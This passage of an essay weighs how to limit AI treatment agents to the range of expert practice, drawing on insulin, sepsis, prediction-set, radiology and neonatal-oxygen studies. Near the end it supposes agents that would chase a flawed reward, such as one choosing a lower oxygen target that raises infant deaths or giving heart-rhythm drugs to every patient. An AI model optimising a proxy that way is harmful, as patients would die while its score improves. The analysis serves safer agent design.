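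*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested a different program on 149 adults with type 2 diabetes in three Shanghai hospitals. Over five days, patients whose doses came from the program spent 76.4% of the time in the target range, compared with 73.6% for patients whose doses came from senior physicians. Neither group had a severe episode of low blood sugar.

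Endocrinologists chose each patient's type of insulin treatment before the comparison began, and the program only adjusted the doses. The main text describes no maximum dose, but physicians reviewed every recommendation on their morning rounds and could change it. They adopted 752 of the 760 recommendations. The other eight may have been harmless, or the physicians may have prevented a serious error. The trial measured the program and its reviewers together, so its results do not show how the program would perform alone.

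The comparison group's doses came from just three physicians, all co-authors of the paper. Each had more than ten years of experience, but three people cannot represent the full range of expert practice.

### What non-inferiority to experts can show

Before the hospital trial began, Ying and colleagues set a margin of 6 percentage points in the share of time patients spent in range, which is nearly an hour and a half a day. The program would pass if the data ruled out a shortfall that large compared with the physicians. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse than the physicians to 8.0 points better, so the program passed. The interval includes zero, so the trial did not show that the program was better.

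The trial provides stronger evidence than an agreement study because it measured blood sugar. If specialists habitually gave too little insulin, a program that gave the right amount would score badly on agreement, but the trial would reveal the specialists' error because the program's patients would spend more time in range.

If the program also gives too little insulin, both groups will do equally badly and the program will pass. ADVICE4U could not rule this out. Both of its groups were in the target range about half the time, while the usual goal is more than 70%. The specialists may not have made a mistake, since the trial recruited people whose diabetes was not well controlled, and nobody may have been able to do better through pump settings alone. But the trial compared the two groups only with each other, so its result would have been the same even if a third method could have kept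 every patient in range for 70% of the day.

Repeated non-inferiority trials can also lower the standard. Suppose physicians keep patients in range 80% of the time. In a large enough trial with a 6-point margin, a program that achieves 75% will probably pass. If hospitals adopt it and the next program is compared only with the first, a program that achieves 70% will probably pass too.

Some trials compare software with a simpler tool instead of with experts. In *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults*, 84 adults with type 1 diabetes used either a program that revised their doses every week or a calculator that did not adapt. After 12 weeks, average HbA1c had fallen from 8.6% in both groups to 8.1% with the program and 8.5% with the calculator. The estimated benefit was 0.40 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.75). This shows that the program's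 adjustments helped, but the trial did not test whether they were as good as a specialist's.

Another adaptive program, ABC4D, did no better than a calculator of this kind. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, reports that patients accepted 78.7% of ABC4D's recommended meal doses and 93.5% of the calculator's. ABC4D's advice may have been no better, or patients may have lost the benefit by changing the doses.

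### Advice on difficult sepsis cases

Experiments with written cases show more directly how advice changes a doctor's choice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied a system that finds 100 past patients similar to the current one and groups them by treatment. It recommends the treatment whose group had the lowest death rate. There are 12 possible treatments, so some of these death rates may be based on only a few patients.

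The researchers first estimated the system's performance from the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations scored better overall than the clinicians' decisions, but not in cases where the system found several plausible but very different treatments. This is a reason for caution about rules that give an agent more freedom where experts disagree, although the researchers identified these cases from the system's own estimates and did not poll doctors.

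The experiment then used six difficult cases based on real patients. For each case, a physician chose one of 14 to 16 plans for fluids and vasopressors over the next four hours. The 228 critical-care physicians who took part each received one of three kinds of advice:

- **Recommended Treatment:** the plan with the lowest estimated risk of death.
- **Options to Consider:** the two or three plans with the lowest estimated risk.
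- **Options to Avoid:** one to three plans with the highest estimated risk.

Each physician also handled one randomly chosen case without advice.

Five experienced critical-care physicians had already scored every plan from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help), without seeing the system's advice. When their scores for a plan differed by more than three points, as happened with 28 of the 88 plans, they discussed it and agreed on a score. For the rest, the researchers used the median score. A plan counted as optimal if no other plan for that patient scored higher.

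Physicians without advice chose an average of 7.7 different plans per case. The panel considered only about four plans per case at least somewhat likely to help. A full-range rule based on these physicians' choices would therefore have permitted an average of at least three plans per case that the panel did not expect to help.

| Advice | Physicians' choices that were optimal | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
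|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| Recommended Treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to Consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to Avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who received advice of any kind did not make significantly better or worse choices than those who received none. Physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. This difference was smaller, and only just significant, in the preregistered analysis, which used the full seven-point scores.

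The single recommendation was often poor, yet the physicians who saw it made good choices. Many moved towards the recommendation without fully adopting it, for example by accepting its advice on fluids but changing the vasopressor. Several said the advice made them think again about the patient.

By contrast, the Options to Consider lists raised the share of physicians who chose a listed plan from 15.6% to 38.5%. Poor lists had about as strong an effect as good ones, raising the share who chose a poor listed plan from 1.8% to 17.8%. When the Options to Avoid lists wrongly included good plans, the share choosing those plans fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Physicians could still choose any plan, so a list can discourage good choices without forbidding them.

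All of these results depend on the panel's scores, so if the five panellists shared an error, the study would have counted a physician who avoided it as making a worse choice.

### Recommendations that depart from guidelines

In *Individualized Therapy Optimization for Type 2 Diabetes*, Lozhkina, Piazza and colleagues (2026) asked 12 general practitioners and 12 endocrinologists to judge an AI model that sometimes departs from treatment guidelines. The researchers first trained the model to reproduce the guidelines, then adjusted it using the results of real treatments at a specialist clinic. For 18 patients in three groups, the physicians compared the model's advice with that of the guidelines.

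For the first group, the model recommended replacing one type of diabetes drug with another while keeping the patient on insulin. Most general practitioners preferred to keep the original drug and cautiously stop the insulin, and they worried about the new drug's cost and side effects. For the second group, the model recommended replacing insulin with an oral drug. The physicians thought this was useful but wanted to reduce the insulin gradually. For the third group, the guidelines recommended reducing insulin, while the model recommended stopping it. The specialists objected that these patients' blood sugar was too high to stop insulin.

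For the second group, the physicians accepted the new treatment but not an abrupt switch to it. A permitted set that only lists treatments would not capture this objection, so a rule based on their judgement would also have to limit how fast the agent may switch treatments.

The study does not show whether the physicians were right to object, because none of the 18 patients received a treatment as a result of it. In older records, patients whose treatment happened to match the model's advice met their goals for blood sugar and weight in 22 of 34 cases (65%). Those whose treatment strictly followed the guidelines met them in 20 of 37 (54%). This difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the authors work for Metadvice, the company that developed the model.

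Lozhkina and colleagues found no significant link between a physician's specialty and willingness to accept the advice, but 24 physicians are too few to rule one out. In the clinic's records, clinicians had strictly followed the guidelines in only 37 of 256 cases, so using the guidelines as a hard limit would have forbidden most of what these specialists did.

### Restricting people to a set of answers

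The sepsis physicians could ignore their lists, but other experiments have forced people to choose from a set, which lets researchers measure the effect of a strict limit.

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) reports an experiment in which 2,751 people identified objects in distorted images. A conformal method reduced the 16 possible labels to a shorter list for each image. People had to choose from the list in the strict version, while in the lenient version they could also choose "Other" and give a label that was not on it.

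Without help, people were right 76.0% of the time, and the image classifier that produced the lists was right 84.8%. People did better with the strict version than with the lenient one at every setting that gave competitive results, even though the strict version guarantees an error whenever the list omits the right label. People using the lenient version have to judge when to distrust the list, and they evidently did not do this well enough to match the strict version's results.

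The best length for the list depends on how often it omits the right label and how often people fail to pick that label when it is there. As an invented example, suppose a short list contains the right label for 90% of images, and people pick it 95% of the time when it is there. They are then right about 86% of the time. If a longer list contains the right label for 98% of images, but the extra options reduce people's success at picking it to 85%, they are right only about 83% of the time. In the experiment, people were more accurate with shorter lists that still contained the right label, unless the image was very easy.

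Average accuracy can rise even when the limit harms some people. Suppose someone would correctly label 76 of 100 images alone. With a strict list, that person gets 14 more images right but mislabels 5 they would have gotten right alone, because the list omits the correct label. Accuracy rises to 85%, but the system has caused five errors. In medicine, those would be five patients whom the doctor would have diagnosed correctly without the system.

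*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) proposes a way to limit how often this happens. The method assumes that anyone who picks the right label from a longer list would also pick it from a shorter list that still contains it. If so, the system causes harm only when a person would have been right alone and the list omits the right label. Designers can therefore estimate the rate of harm from people's unaided answers, before anyone uses the system, and choose lists that keep it below a stated limit. Nobody can check the assumption directly, because a person who has made a decision with one list cannot make it afresh with another. Using data from two human experiments, Straitouri and colleagues found that lists that led to more accurate decisions could also cause more of this harm.

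The way a system chooses the length of each list also affects accuracy. For *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), Cresswell and colleagues divided 450 paid participants among three tasks and three conditions: no list, a list of fixed length, or a conformal list that was longer when the model was less certain. Both kinds of list contained the right answer equally often, but people were significantly more accurate with the conformal lists in all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. In the task of identifying emotions, people were fastest with no list.

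These results do not establish the best way for a person to use a list. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the ideal use of a prediction set is not well defined.

### Varying the width of the set

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extended this research from single answers to a series of actions. In the experiment, 1,600 people played a game in which they tried to stop a wildfire from spreading across a map by choosing one burning square to extinguish at each step.

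An AI agent scored every burning square from 0 to 1. The player could choose only squares whose score was close enough to the best score, and the researchers randomly varied how close it had to be. The strictest setting left the player almost no choice but to follow the agent, while the loosest allowed any burning square.

Players did best when they could choose from a narrow set of squares, those with scores within about 0.1 of the best. Their results were about 30% better than those of people playing without restrictions and about 2% better than the agent's own, a small but statistically significant improvement. These results suggest that the players noticed something the agent had missed, but made many serious mistakes when they could choose freely.

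Unlike the medical studies described above, this experiment randomises the width of a permitted set and measures the outcome. However, an agent created the set and a person chose from it, whereas the proposal takes the set from experts' behaviour and lets an AI agent choose. The players were also not wildfire experts, and the agent's scores estimated how well each action would work, not how often experts would take it. Straitouri and colleagues describe the task as a toy game and call for studies of real decisions.

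Each insulin trial compared a single version of a program with either physicians or a simpler calculator, so these trials cannot show the effect of changing an agent's limits. *The Advisor Pro Direct Study*, a trial registered on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, comes somewhat closer to testing such a limit. In its software group, Advisor Pro's recommendations go directly to patients unless a patient's glucose data meet preset safety criteria, in which case a physician must first approve the recommendations. But the criteria are the same for the whole software group, so the trial cannot show whether stricter or looser criteria would be better.

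The field still lacks a trial that compares permitted sets of different widths for the same agent with the same reward. In one group, the agent could choose only doses that at least 30% of experts would give. In a second, it could choose any dose that at least 5% would give, and in a third, physicians could choose the doses. If patients did better with the wider set than the narrower one, that would mean the narrower set excluded useful doses, and if they did worse, that the agent chose badly among the rarer doses.

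Insulin would be a practical place to start, because blood sugar responds within hours. If patients varied as much as they did in the Shanghai hospitals, a trial would need about 170 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in time in range. A sepsis trial would need about 6,000 patients per group to have the same chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 20% to 18%.

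## Why experts differ and how often they are wrong together

The reason the experts differ largely determines whether a wider or narrower permitted set would be better for patients. The counts in the five-dose example could have several causes, and the right limit is different for each.

| Why the clinicians might differ | A suitable limit |
|---|---|
| Several doses work equally well | Permit all of those doses |
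| Some clinicians lack a relevant fact | Get the fact before choosing a dose |
| Some clinicians judge better than others | Permit only what the better ones choose |
| Clinicians follow the habits of their hospital or region | Compare outcomes between places |
| Each clinician errs at random | Keep to doses near the middle of the spread |

A limit that suits one cause of disagreement can be harmful with another. Keeping an agent to the middle of the range of clinicians' doses is sensible if their errors are random, but if the best clinicians are a small group at one end, this limit excludes the dose they would choose.

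### Missing facts and medical ambiguity

HealthBench is a collection of health conversations for testing language models. For part of it, physicians read a conversation, a model's answer and one criterion, then marked whether the answer met the criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians.

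The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. About 94% of the cases had only two graders, so physicians as a whole are probably split on more of them. If 80% of all physicians would pass an answer, two physicians picked at random would disagree about it only 32% of the time.

The researchers estimated that the identity of the physician explained 2.4% of the variation in the labels and the criterion explained 15.8%, which left 81.8% unexplained. Few physicians were therefore consistently strict or lenient. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so screening out eccentric experts would hardly have narrowed the spread.

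Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the unexplained 81.8% to chance and to physicians reacting differently to particular cases. But some of it must come from differences in answer quality that both graders can see. The disagreement rate implies that these differences make up roughly a quarter of the unexplained variation.

No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody can tell how much of the remaining disagreement is due to chance. The paper cites a study in which pathologists reviewed borderline breast biopsies a second time and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If an expert would choose differently a week later, the difference between the two choices isn't evidence that both are sound.

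Other physicians had already classified the kind of uncertainty in some of the conversations, which let the researchers test two explanations for disagreement.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Share with disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or unclear wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement (odds ratio 2.55). Genuine medical ambiguity had no measurable effect (odds ratio 1.01, interval 0.82 to 1.25).

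This is evidence against treating disagreement as a sign that several actions are acceptable. If it were, we would expect physicians to disagree most where medicine has no settled answer. Suppose a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child but doesn't mention the child's weight. Physicians who assume different weights will recommend different doses. Each dose may be right for the assumed weight, but they cannot all suit this child. A KL budget would give an agent extra freedom here, when the agent ought to ask for the weight.

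The result about ambiguity may not carry over to treatment, though, because these physicians were grading answers. Two physicians can agree that an answer rightly calls the evidence unsettled and still prescribe different drugs.

Missing information also accounts for only part of the disagreement. If filling the gaps had lowered the dispute rate in those 3,420 cases to 13.2%, the rate for cases without uncertainty, the table would have about 31% fewer disputed cases.

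### Differences in skill

Radiologists may read the same chest X-rays differently because some are more cautious or more skilled than others. Suppose 20 of 100 patients have pneumonia. One radiologist diagnoses it in 24 patients, 18 of whom have it. Another diagnoses it in 30 patients, but only 16 of them have it. The first radiologist misses two cases and the second misses four. Extra caution alone would have led the second to miss fewer cases than the first, so the second must be less accurate.

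David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu used more than 4 million potential cases to compare how often radiologists diagnosed pneumonia with how many cases they missed. According to SIEPR, the Stanford institute where they did the work, skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases. This figure does not cover every disagreement about who has pneumonia.

Skill and caution are also linked. In their model, radiologists know their readings are unreliable and compensate, for example by ordering more tests to avoid missing cases. Experts who seem to follow a cautious school of thought may therefore just find the images hard to read. An agent that treats their high rate of diagnosis as one of several reasonable styles would copy a response to a weakness it may not have.

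Building the permitted set from only the most skilled experts is difficult because it is hard to identify them without data on outcomes. Seniority may not help. In *Can clinicians identify community-acquired pneumonia on ultralow-dose CT?*, ten clinicians read the same 128 scans after a training course. Individual clinicians found 62% to 94% of the pneumonia cases and correctly cleared 30% to 89% of the patients without pneumonia. The five junior clinicians did slightly better than the five consultants, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study took a radiologist's reading as the right answer, so these figures partly measure agreement with another expert.

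### Too many tests and too few

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) found a case where the same doctors tested both too much and too little. So when some doctors order a test often and others rarely, we can't assume that the right rate lies somewhere in between.

The researchers studied 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a highly ranked hospital. When physicians suspect a heart attack, they can order a stress test or a catheterisation, in which a cardiologist inserts an instrument into the heart's arteries to look for a blockage. The researchers trained a program to predict, from information available at the start of the visit, whether a test would lead to treatment. They then checked what happened to patients whose records they had not used to train it.

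The tests cost about $90,000 per year of life gained on average, which looked worthwhile, but 62% of them cost more than $150,000 per year of life gained, a common cutoff for good value. Among the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, the tests cost about $1.35 million per year of life gained.

Physicians also tested only 38.3% of the patients in the highest-risk group. That alone doesn't prove they were wrong, because they had information the program lacked. Adding electrocardiogram readings (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of the patients who had them. The researchers therefore looked at outcomes instead of relying on the predictions. Of the untested patients with the highest predicted risk, 15.6% had a major heart problem or died within 30 days. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when that risk reaches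 2%.

A natural experiment supported this finding. Staff on some shifts ordered more tests than staff on others, and patients did not choose their shift. Among high-risk patients, those who arrived during the shifts that tested most were 2.5 percentage points less likely to die in the following year, a reduction of 32%. Across all patients, the extra testing had no significant effect, because most of it went to people who did not need it.

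An agent that copied the shifts that tested least would avoid some wasteful tests, but those shifts also tested fewer of the patients in danger. An agent that tested at a rate halfway between the high and low testers would still order some wasteful tests and miss some patients in danger. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found signs that physicians thought about risk too simply and gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. If so, the physicians share an error that leads them to test some patients too much and others too little.

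A permitted set can still allow an agent to correct this error if it groups patients by risk. Physicians tested 2.9% of all patients, so a rule that requires support from 5% of experts would forbid testing altogether if it put every emergency patient in one group. In the highest-risk group, the testing rate is well above 5%. An agent that always tested those patients would use about 0.96 nats of a 2-nat budget. The same budget also lets it test none of them, so the agent has to use its evidence about outcomes to decide.

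### Local habits

How often doctors use a treatment can depend on where they work. *Small area variations in health care delivery* (1973), by John Wennberg and Alan Gittelsohn, reported wide differences in the use of health services between neighbouring communities in Vermont. Children in Morrisville were more than ten times as likely to have their tonsils out as children in Middlebury, according to Kent Stater's *Discovering the epidemic of overtreatment*. Wennberg later found a similar pattern in Maine. Dartmouth Medicine reports that tonsil operations there cost 85 cents per resident in some communities and $4.55 in others.

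These figures do not show which town was right. The 1973 study concluded that there was considerable uncertainty about how well the services worked. Wennberg later separated the variation into categories with different causes, which makes it more useful for setting limits.

*Unwarranted variations in healthcare delivery* (Wennberg, 2002) describes *preference-sensitive* care as care for which two or more options are medically acceptable. For example, a woman with early breast cancer can have either the tumour or the whole breast removed. Both operations belong in the permitted set, but the choice should be the patient's. Wennberg found that in practice the choice depended more on medical opinion than on the patient's preference. An agent that picks whichever operation scores better on its reward would also take that choice away from the patient.

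*Effective* care has proven benefits and no serious trade-offs, so nearly every eligible patient should get it. One example at the time was giving a beta-blocker, a heart drug, to patients leaving hospital after a heart attack. Wennberg compared regions that contained leading heart hospitals and found that the share of ideal candidates who received the drug ranged from fewer than 40% in the worst region to 83% in the best. *Time to tackle unwarranted variations in practice*, a later article by Wennberg, puts the right rate for this kind of care at 100% of the patients who need it under guidelines.

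Even in the best region, doctors withheld the drug from 17% of ideal candidates, so a rule that requires support from 5% of experts would have let an agent withhold it, as would a KL budget of 2 nats. In the worst region, an agent that copied the majority would have withheld it from everyone. The doctors shared an error about how to treat patients, even though the evidence for the drug was already public. A list of necessary treatments, which a RAND/UCLA panel can produce, would have caught the error.

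*Supply-sensitive* care depends on how many doctors and hospital beds a region has. In the last six months of life, patients saw specialists fewer than 4 times on average in some regions and 23 times in others. Wennberg reports that regions with more visits and hospital stays did not have longer life expectancy. He also found that doctors had trouble believing the supply of beds affected their decisions. They would therefore not mention this influence when explaining those decisions, but it would still be present in the records an agent learns from.

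Local habits can also make the expert spread look narrower than it is. New Haven residents were more than twice as likely as Bostonians to have heart bypass surgery, while Bostonians were twice as likely to have surgery on the arteries in the neck. The two populations were similar and had nearly the same overall rate of surgery. An agent trained only in Boston would learn Boston's habits as if they were the whole profession's judgement. Pooling the two cities would widen the permitted set and let researchers compare outcomes. Pooling would not help with the beta-blocker, because doctors underused it everywhere.

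### When the range contains the right answer

We can calculate how much a shared error weakens a limit based on the range of expert opinions. Suppose five experts each estimate the right dose for a patient, and their errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low. The range of their estimates misses the right dose only if all five err in the same direction. The chance of this is 2 × (1/2)^5, or about 6%, so the range contains the right dose about 94% of the time.

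Now suppose the experts share a bias towards low doses. Each expert's error is the shared bias plus an individual error, and the individual errors follow a bell curve. If the bias equals one standard deviation of the individual errors, each expert has an 84% chance of going too low. All five go too low 42% of the time, so the range contains the right dose only 58% of the time. If the bias is two standard deviations, the range contains the right dose 11% of the time.

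The table shows what happens as the panel grows. The widths are in standard deviations of the individual errors.

| Number of experts | Average width of the range | Contains the right dose, no bias | Bias of 1 | Bias of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 94% | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 3.1 | 99.8% | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | 3.7 | Over 99.9% | 97% | 37% |
| 100 | 5.0 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 90% |

A large enough panel will therefore nearly always include somebody whose estimate is on the other side of the right dose. But a larger panel also extends the range further in the wrong direction. If the bias is two standard deviations downward, the lowest of five estimates is on average about 3.2 standard deviations below the right dose, and the lowest of 100 is about 4.5 below it. The full-range rule then permits some very bad doses along with the right one, and the agent needs good evidence to tell them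 apart.

Permitting only the middle half of the estimates, to avoid the bad doses, can exclude the right dose too. With a bias of one standard deviation and a large panel, the middle half runs from about 0.3 to 1.7 standard deviations below the right dose. Asking more experts makes the problem worse. With five experts, the range of the middle three estimates contains the right dose by chance about 18% of the time, and that probability falls toward zero as the panel grows.

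All of this assumes that the designer knows the size of the bias, which is normally unknown. The designer can estimate it from past cases if the right answer is now known. In *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (2006), Larrick and Soll use the term *bracketing* for two estimates that fall on opposite sides of the truth. Averaging two such estimates gives an error smaller than the average of their two errors, because the errors partly cancel.

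Two experts with no shared bias should bracket the truth, with one estimate too high and the other too low, half the time. With a shared bias of one standard deviation, they do so about 27% of the time, and with a bias of two, about 4%. If pairs of clinicians had bracketed the right dose in only a quarter of past cases, a designer would have reason to distrust the middle of their range. The bracketing rate can also reveal shared errors that the average error hides. If experts all choose too high a dose for some patients and too low a dose for others, their average error can be close to zero, but the bracketing rate will still be low.

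### Shared errors in physics

Physicists often learn how wrong an old measurement was because later measurements are far more precise, whereas doctors rarely learn what the best dose would have been.

Physicists usually publish an estimate with an interval that should contain the true value. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) found that for 306 estimates of particle properties, 98% intervals missed 7% of the time instead of 2%. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, between 7% and 57% of the intervals missed, with a median of 14%. Physicists were thus often overconfident. These figures do not show how many of the errors were shared, since an interval can also miss because of one laboratory's mistake.

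Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and comparisons between laboratories. If the stated uncertainties were right and errors followed a bell curve, two measurements of the same quantity would differ by more than twice their combined uncertainty 4.6% of the time. The actual rate was 18% in medical research and 22% for physical constants.

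Bailey compared measurements only with each other, so this check, like an agreement test, cannot detect a shared error. The rates of disagreement reflect errors that laboratories do not share, and any shared errors are additional.

The data contain a hint that results agree better when researchers know the expected answer. When laboratories measured the same sample without knowing what others had found, the results differed by more than twice their combined uncertainty in 35% of comparisons. In particle physics, where researchers usually know the earlier results, the figure was 16%. The two groups also differ in other ways, including the quality of the laboratories, so the gap proves little by itself.

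The speed of light is a clearer case. Isaac's *Escape from Zanzibar* describes how measurements between 1935 and 1941 converged on the wrong value. Four of the results were 299,774, 299,771, 299,771 and 299,776 km/s, while the accepted value in 1957 was 299,792.5 km/s. The average of the four is about 19.5 km/s too low, roughly eight times their standard deviation of about 2.4 km/s. With a shared error that large, even the range of 100 similar results would almost certainly have missed the true value.

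The physicist Raymond Birge reviewed measurements of the speed of light in 1942 and recommended 299,776 km/s, with an uncertainty of 4 km/s. He had good reasons, since two of the measurements rested on about 3,000 observations each and different methods gave similar answers. In 1957, he looked back at eight results by six investigators using four methods, and all eight were wrong in the same direction. If the errors had been independent and unbiased, the chance of this happening would have been less than 1%.

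The eight results had also agreed about twice as well as expected from their stated uncertainties. Birge thought this happened because a new experiment usually gives poor results at first, so the investigator looks for faults in the equipment and stops looking when the result gets close to the accepted value. Even if each physicist does this honestly, the published results can still cluster around an old mistake. Doctors who adjust a treatment until it resembles what their colleagues would do could produce the same pattern, in which case close agreement among them would be weak evidence that they are right.

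Engineers who used the speed of light to measure distances were the first to notice the problem. During the Second World War, the British radar system Oboe guided aircraft by timing radio signals, which travel at the speed of light. Its engineers found that the official value gave consistently wrong distances, and that 299,787.6 km/s removed most of the error. Carl Aslakson found a similar discrepancy in an American system when he compared its distances with ground surveys. After checking his equipment and calculations for other faults, he calculated the speed of light from the surveyed distances and published a value of 299,792.4 km/s in 1949.

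## Cases in which accepted practice was harmful or too narrow

A wrong value for the speed of light gave radar engineers wrong distances almost at once. Doctors rarely get such quick feedback, and they have sometimes needed a large randomised trial to learn that a common treatment was killing patients.

### Oxygen for premature infants

Very premature infants often need extra oxygen, but too much can damage their eyes and too little can kill them. A 2013 letter from the US Department of Health and Human Services describes how doctors first gave too much and then too little. In the 1940s, high oxygen was standard care, and an eye disease called retinopathy of prematurity began to blind thousands of infants. Trials in the 1950s showed that less oxygen meant less blindness, so doctors cut it sharply. A 1973 analysis estimated that this cut may have led to about 16 deaths for each infant whose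 sight it saved. An AI agent restricted to the range of expert opinion at the time would have blinded infants in 1950 and probably let others die in 1960.

By the 2000s, clinicians were adjusting oxygen according to *saturation*, the share of haemoglobin in the blood that is carrying oxygen. American guidelines recommended keeping it between 85% and 95%. The SUPPORT Study Group tested the two ends of that range in *Target Ranges of Oxygen Saturation in Extremely Preterm Infants* (2010). It randomly assigned 1,316 infants, born after 24 to 27 weeks of pregnancy, to a target of 85–89% or 91–95%. The researchers altered the monitors so that staff aimed for a reading of 88–92% in both groups and did not know which group an infant was in.

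| Outcome | Target of 85–89% | Target of 91–95% |
|---|---|---|
| Death before leaving hospital | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| Severe retinopathy among survivors | 8.6% | 17.9% |
| Death or severe retinopathy | 28.3% | 32.1% |

The last row shows the trial's main measure, which counts a death and a case of severe eye disease equally. The difference on this measure was not statistically significant. An agent rewarded on it would have tended to choose the lower target, which would have improved its score even though more infants died.

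The difference in deaths was only just significant. A trial would need about 1,700 infants per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size, and SUPPORT had about 660. Pooling SUPPORT with four similar trials gives stronger evidence. *Strategies for the prevention of bronchopulmonary dysplasia* reports that the lower target raised the risk of death by 17% in the pooled data (95% confidence interval 4% to 31%). Results differed between the trials. In the Canadian trial, death rates under the two targets were 16.6% and 15.3%, according to *Retinopathy of prematurity*. That trial's researchers still thought a target of 85–95% might be prudent, according to RT Magazine's *Researchers Remain Uncertain of Ideal SpO2 Levels in Preterm Infants*. International bodies now recommend 90–95%, according to *Automated Oxygen Delivery in Neonatal Intensive Care*.

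It is disputed whether the lower target was accepted practice at all. Cortés-Puch, Wesley and colleagues gathered reports from more than 100 intensive-care units for newborns in *Usual Care and Informed Consent in Clinical Trials of Oxygen Management* (2016). Many units let oxygen saturation fall to 85–88%, but with one exception from the early 1990s, they all set the upper limit at 92% or higher. At 11 of the 14 units with detailed recordings, at least three-quarters of the readings were above 89%. Two of the researchers worked for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that had attacked the trial, but the published limits are easy to check.

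The agent's options would therefore have depended on how its designer wrote the rule. If the rule permitted any saturation between 85% and 95%, the agent could have held every infant at 85–89% for weeks, which hardly any unit did. If the rule permitted only the target ranges that units actually used, it would have forbidden a target of 85–89%, even though a single reading of 87% was ordinary. The two rules show the practical effect of the earlier choice between limiting each step and limiting the whole course of treatment.

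The agent would also have had a reason to choose the lower oxygen target. The SUPPORT researchers cite a comparison of five units in which 27% of infants needed treatment for severe retinopathy where the target was 88–98%, and 6% where it was 70–90%. Deaths did not differ significantly. A program trained on such records would have predicted that a lower target would protect infants' sight without increasing deaths.

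### The dispute over consent

In its March 2013 letter, HHS found that the trial's consent forms broke federal rules because they did not describe the foreseeable risks of blindness, brain damage and death. The template for the forms told parents that all the treatments were standard care, so there was "no predictable increase in risk for your baby". HHS rejected that reasoning because doctors used the whole range, while the trial confined each infant to one end of it.

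The investigators Carlo, Bell and Walsh defended themselves in *Oxygen-Saturation Targets in Extremely Preterm Infants*, replying that 24.1% of the infants who were not enrolled had died, a higher rate than in either group of the trial. Lantos, in *SUPPORTing Premature Infants*, quotes these figures and argues that ordinary care exposed infants to variation no better than random, so joining the trial may have added no risk.

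That comparison between infants in the trial and those outside it is weak, because infants were not enrolled at random. If healthier infants were more likely to join, they would have died less often even if the trial did not help them. Several SUPPORT investigators had published an article on whether the enrolled infants were typical. But the critics cannot show that the trial raised deaths overall either, because it had no group that received ordinary care.

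OHRP (2013), the HHS office that protects people in research, sent a second letter in June saying that it had never questioned whether the trial's design was ethical. It put enforcement on hold while it prepared clearer guidance, but did not change its view of the consent forms. According to one hospital's form, many units aimed for 88–92%, so joining the trial moved infants from the middle of the range towards its ends. Families also sued and lost. In *Looney v. Moore*, an appeals court held that Alabama law required an actual injury and that the families had not shown one.

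OHRP's argument applies to AI agents too, and it is a reason to limit how often an agent takes each permitted action.

### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die. In the 1980s, many cardiologists therefore prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), patients needed at least six extra beats an hour to take part, and had mild symptoms or none. They first tried the drugs openly. Only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed entered the main comparison, which randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo.

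NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) reports that after an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The trial had stopped giving both drugs in April 1989. Maloney's *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989) cites the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking them at the time. Flecainide is also the drug that Utah officials proposed removing from the list for automated renewals.

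The drugs had suppressed extra heartbeats, the measure cardiologists were watching, in every patient who was randomised. CAST is thus a real example of an error that can occur in both expert judgment and an agent's reward. An agent rewarded for suppressing extra beats would have given the drugs to everybody and recorded a success each time.

The range of expert practice included safer options than the drugs tested in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). In a national survey, about half of the 252 cardiologists who replied said they would give drugs for irregular heartbeats to patients like those in CAST. The other half would not, which was how the trial treated its placebo group. Among those who would treat, the most common first choice was a beta-blocker, which improves survival. Nearly any rule based on practice would have let an agent choose these safer options, so the outcome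 would have depended on the agent's reward and evidence.

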